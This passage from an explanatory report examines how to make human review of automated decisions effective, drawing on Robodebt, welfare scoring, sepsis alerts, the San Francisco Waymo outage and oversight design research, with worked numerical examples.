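The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge, freedom to disagree and the intention to reduce harm) and adds a list of things that an employer can do to bring them about:

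- Give reviewers enough time, and make sure that nobody suffers for overriding the system.
- Show them examples of the system's failures during training, which research has found can reduce automation bias.
- Have them record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, if the decision isn't urgent.
- Have a second person check critical decisions, ideally without knowing what the first one decided.

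The intention to reduce harm is probably the hardest of these conditions to secure. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one without that feature. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which training in how the software works wouldn't change.

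For unforeseen cases, the first and third measures look most useful. A clerk who decides before she sees the 94% has to open the file to decide. But the EDPS doesn't report a trial of the whole package, so its list of conditions is sensible but unproven.

### Finding out whether the review is real

Human review has been mostly nominal at several public bodies. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices.

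In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An inspector who read only the official procedures would have concluded that people oversaw the decisions in both countries.

One way to check whether human review works is to count how often reviewers follow the software. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. According to Green, European and British data protection regulators have warned that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated.

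By itself, though, a rate of 95% is hard to interpret. In an invented example, three clerks each receive the same 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| Clerk | Recommendations followed | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Mistakes in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and judges perfectly | 95% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules every twentieth file without reading it | 95% | About 5 | About 95 | About 190 |
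| Always clicks "confirm" | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two clerks have the same rate, although one makes no mistakes and the other does harm. The third looks worst on this measure but makes far fewer mistakes than the second. If a regulator demanded a minimum number of overrides, the third clerk could comply by copying the second.

A better audit would use cases with known answers. Airport security does something like this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model for keeping reviewers alert. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them.

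A council could plant invented claims among the real ones, each with an innocent explanation somewhere in the bank statement. Suppose a clerk opens only half of her files but always finds the explanation when she looks. Her chance of getting all ten planted claims right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so even a small test would almost certainly expose her. If careful clerks start failing when the workload rises, the council could also learn that it isn't giving them enough time.

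Planted claims, like the tests of models described earlier, can't cover cases that nobody has thought of. But they do show whether a clerk opens the file, and a clerk who doesn't open it can't properly review those unforeseen cases either.

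## What other safeguards are there besides a human reviewer?

A council can plant fake claims to check whether its clerks open the files, but even careful clerks may be too few when hundreds of strange claims arrive in one day. People who would rely on institutions and safe design think that safety in unforeseen cases depends mostly on decisions made before anyone uses the system. Those decisions cover what the software may do by itself, what happens while a case waits, and who can turn the system off.

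This view is attractive mainly because such decisions can cover cases nobody imagined. A ban on stopping benefits automatically, for example, would cover the widow's case. Green has a similar reason for demanding that agencies justify a system before they use it. Even Gaube and colleagues, who want to strengthen human oversight, treat it as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, because people can't deal with every risk.

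### Limits on where a system may operate

A company that runs driverless taxis in California has to state its cars' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they may drive. Such a limit keeps the cars away from some unfamiliar cases, but it also rules out ordinary trips they would have handled well.

A limit works only if somebody can easily tell when the system has reached it. In May 2026, driverless cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into active construction zones, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In November, three more entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, starting 11 November. The company stopped using freeways throughout the United States, according to *Waymo pauses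 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas.

Keeping a self-driving car off all freeways is easier to enforce than keeping it out of construction zones, because the car needs only a map to avoid freeways but must detect construction zones and determine that they are closed. However, a freeway ban also stops trips on freeways with no roadworks.

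The council has the same choice. It could bar its software from acting on bereaved claimants' cases, but the software can't identify who is bereaved. It could instead bar the software from acting on the case of anyone over 65, which is easy to check. That might protect the widow, but it would also send the clerks thousands of routine files.

### A second system that fails for different reasons

Another safeguard is an independent system that checks the main one. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

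Suppose the council's software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims, and a second program that checks its decisions usually misses one mistake in ten. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the mistakes, ten mistakes get through. If 30 of the 100 mistakes happen because both programs lack the same fact, the second program misses all 30, plus seven of the other 70, so 37 get through. If it also wrongly questions 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, somebody has to settle 261 disagreements, only 63 of which are real mistakes.

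A program that learned from the same 300,000 claims would therefore be a poor check. One that reads the names on the bank statement would be much better, because it could find the undertaker. Similarly, the warning sensors were useful in the American missile alarms of 1980 because their data hadn't passed through the faulty computer.

Two systems can also interfere with each other, which was partly why Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the Tempe crash.

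### Counting alerts across a hospital

Some failures are visible only across many cases. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff when a patient's electronic records show signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes it as in use at hundreds of US hospitals.

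When COVID-19 arrived, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that a model was sending too many alerts. The hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patient population, according to Finlayson and colleagues (2021).

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the records. They covered four health systems from November 2019 to late April 2020. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, the total number of alerts per day rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled:

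1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2

A nurse who gets an alert about a feverish man can't tell from his case alone whether he has sepsis or the model has mistaken COVID-19 for it, but she can notice that something has changed when she keeps getting alerts on a half-empty ward.

Large hospitals can detect a change in their alert counts sooner than small ones. If alerts arrive independently, the daily count at a hospital that averages 100 will usually be within about 10 (the square root of 100) of that average, so 143 stands out on the first day. A hospital that averages four a day would need 25 days to collect as much evidence. Small hospitals could detect a change sooner by pooling their counts.

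The alert counts don't show that the model had become less accurate. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* notes that the researchers didn't test this. Hospitals had fewer patients, but those patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even accurate alerts could have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals' procedures assume sepsis is bacterial.

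The hospital had a reason to act without settling that question. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Turning off the model meant that patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis lost a possible early warning, but the hospital could accept that because its doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. A council that has dismissed its experienced clerks would find it much harder to switch off its software.

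### When referrals outnumber the reviewers

Suppose the council's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 1% of them to people, by whatever rule. Five reviewers who each handle 20 cases a day can just keep up with the 100 referrals. If something then changes in the town and the software starts referring 12%, the same five reviewers will have 1,200 cases a day to review.

The council can let the cases queue, tell the reviewers to hurry, or fall back on a safe default, a harmless arrangement that applies until someone reviews the case. To compare these options, suppose every referral is a recommendation to stop a benefit, and 120 of the 1,200 are wrong. A reviewer with 24 minutes per file catches nine in ten of the wrong recommendations. If she has to review 240 files in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each and catches two in ten. She never overrules a correct recommendation.

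| Response on the first day | People wrongly without benefit that night | People wrongly still receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, with payments stopped while people wait | 111 | 0 |
| Hurried approval | 96 | 0 |
| Safe default: queue, with payments continuing | 1 | 990 |

People go without money while they wait in the queue, and reviewers don't reach the last of the first day's cases until 11 working days later. If the surge lasts five days, the backlog reaches 5,500 cases, and it won't shrink afterwards because five reviewers can only just handle the ordinary 100 a day. Even with ten reviewers, the council would need another 55 working days to clear it.

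Hurried approval leaves the 96 people who wrongly lost their benefit with a final decision against them, and the file shows that a person approved it. It still looks best to a manager who counts only open cases, because none are left at the end of the day.

Continuing the payments protects nearly everyone who is entitled to them, but the council also sends money to 990 people who shouldn't get it, and it will never recover some of that money. Anyone who learns how to make a claim look strange can also keep receiving payments. The council can limit the loss by borrowing reviewers from elsewhere, but it has to arrange that before the surge.

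Doing nothing for a while is fairly harmless when the decision is about benefits. Driverless cars usually default to stopping and asking for help, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025). One evening in San Francisco, many cars did that at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

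Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

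Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its taxi service. The first hours went smoothly. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the outage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to move the others. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the 1,593 are stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.)

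Waymo hasn't said how many requests its cars made, so we can't work out the referral rate. But CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 cars per helper. That is plenty of helpers when cars seldom ask for help. If one car in ten asks at the same moment, each helper has three or four cars waiting, and each car may be holding up a street.

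*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved, while the city counts at least four.

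A single car that waits at a dark junction is being cautious, but several waiting cars can block the junction. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have had to free them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate problem. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed.

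More helpers might not have been enough. A Waymo spokesperson said in an article reposted by LightSource that the outage had also affected local connectivity, which delayed some answers. Waymo didn't mention this in its filing to the CPUC. If connectivity was an important cause of the delays, the power cut both triggered the cars' requests for help and made them harder to answer. A council whose reviewers all work through one computer network runs the same risk.

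Suspending the service didn't clear the streets either. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). An operator can stop a benefit system in a second, but taking a fleet off the road requires a place to send the cars and a clear route there.

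### Preparing for the next outage

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, much like a count of sepsis alerts. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for help less often. This reduces the load by giving up some human checks, which seems reasonable for cars that had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But it prepares the cars for a power cut, which is now a known case, whereas after an earthquake a dark signal might be next to a broken road. In the Cyprus Mail article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle that too.

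California has addressed parts of the problem with rules it adopted in April and is phasing in, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. These powers are useful in events nobody has planned for, because an official can close a street without knowing why the cars have stopped. They are less useful if a car can't move until an overworked helper responds.

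Both state regulators said they were looking into the outage, but neither the DMV's announcement nor CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September draft, gives findings on its causes. The most detailed accounts therefore come from Waymo and the city, which disagree about what should happen next. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety issue for its new rules. The city wants mandatory emergency plans, with requirements that increase with fleet size.

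### A hundred councils with the same software

A council with too many referrals could borrow reviewers from its neighbours, as long as the neighbours aren't in the same position.

Suppose 100 councils each have a surge like the one above on one day in every 100. If the surges have unrelated causes, on an average day about one council has 1,100 more cases than it can handle. The other 99 councils have 495 reviewers, who could clear the excess by taking two or three cases each. If all 100 councils use one model and the same event causes a surge in all of them, they have 110,000 extra cases on the same day and no reviewers to lend each other, even though each council has surges no more often than before.

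The Epic Sepsis Model shows how widely institutions can share a system, but the alert counts don't show how much the sharing mattered. The pandemic reached all the hospitals and might have disrupted several different models in the same weeks. The hospitals' results also differed. The share of patients who triggered alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while results varied more at smaller ones.

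Sharing a model also makes it possible to fix a problem everywhere once it has been found in one place. If one council finds out about funeral collections, the supplier can fix the software for all of them, and Waymo could update its whole fleet after problems on a single evening. But this helps only after the problem has occurred once. To handle the first occurrence, the councils would need some reviewers who can work without the shared software, or a default that is still safe when everybody uses it at once.

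### Designing the overseer's job

Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It separates the task, including the people who use the AI for it, from oversight of the task, which has at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns and change the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. People in every layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem they can't solve to another layer.

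The framework's conditions for effective monitoring and intervention amount to five questions. For the evening of the power cut, they would be:

- Is the right information available? Each helper could see a car's request, but the company hadn't yet set up its alert for a surge in such requests.
- Can people notice it? Someone answering one car after another may not notice that hundreds are asking the same thing.
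- Do they interpret it correctly? A rise in requests could mean a few broken traffic lights or a city-wide emergency.
- Are they able to act? A helper can answer a car, but somebody with more authority has to suspend the service.
- Is the action feasible at that moment? Fetching a car is slow when the streets are jammed.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that an organisation fills in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring example showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

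A well-planned oversight role can still be unpleasant to do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrated on borderline marks or chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

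Reviewers with those preferences may skip or delay unforeseen cases. A reviewer who concentrates on borderline cases would skip the widow, because her 94% isn't borderline. One who picks the most enjoyable files may put off the strangest ones.

The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to colleagues. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from these wishes and a theory of good work, which calls for stimulation, mastery, agency, contact with others and tolerable demands. The considerations address the overseer's need to want to do the job well, which training alone may not meet. They also give a council another reason, besides keeping clerks' skills fresh, to let clerks decide some claims from start to finish.

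### What has been tested

Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from emergencies and worked examples, and little comes from trials comparing organisations with and without them.

| Proposal | Evidence so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving | Whether people are safer overall if the same trips move to city streets |
| Safe default | The San Francisco outage | How to choose a default that is safe when a whole fleet uses it |
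| Independent second system | Separate warning sensors in 1980, and simulations of the Volvo's braking | How often both systems would fail on the same unforeseen case |
| Group monitoring and switching off | Alert counts from 24 hospitals, and Michigan's decision | Whether patients did better without the alerts |
| Dagstuhl framework | Four examples worked through by its designers | Whether organisations that use it prevent more harm |
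| Better-designed oversight work | Four workshops that ended with paper prototypes | Whether reviewers with the new screens catch more mistakes |

An organisation can test some of this cheaply before an emergency. San Francisco wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. The council could run its own drill by sending its reviewers 1,200 invented files one morning without warning. It would find out who has the authority to declare a surge, whether payments continue while cases wait, and how soon a reviewer starts clicking "confirm" without reading the files.
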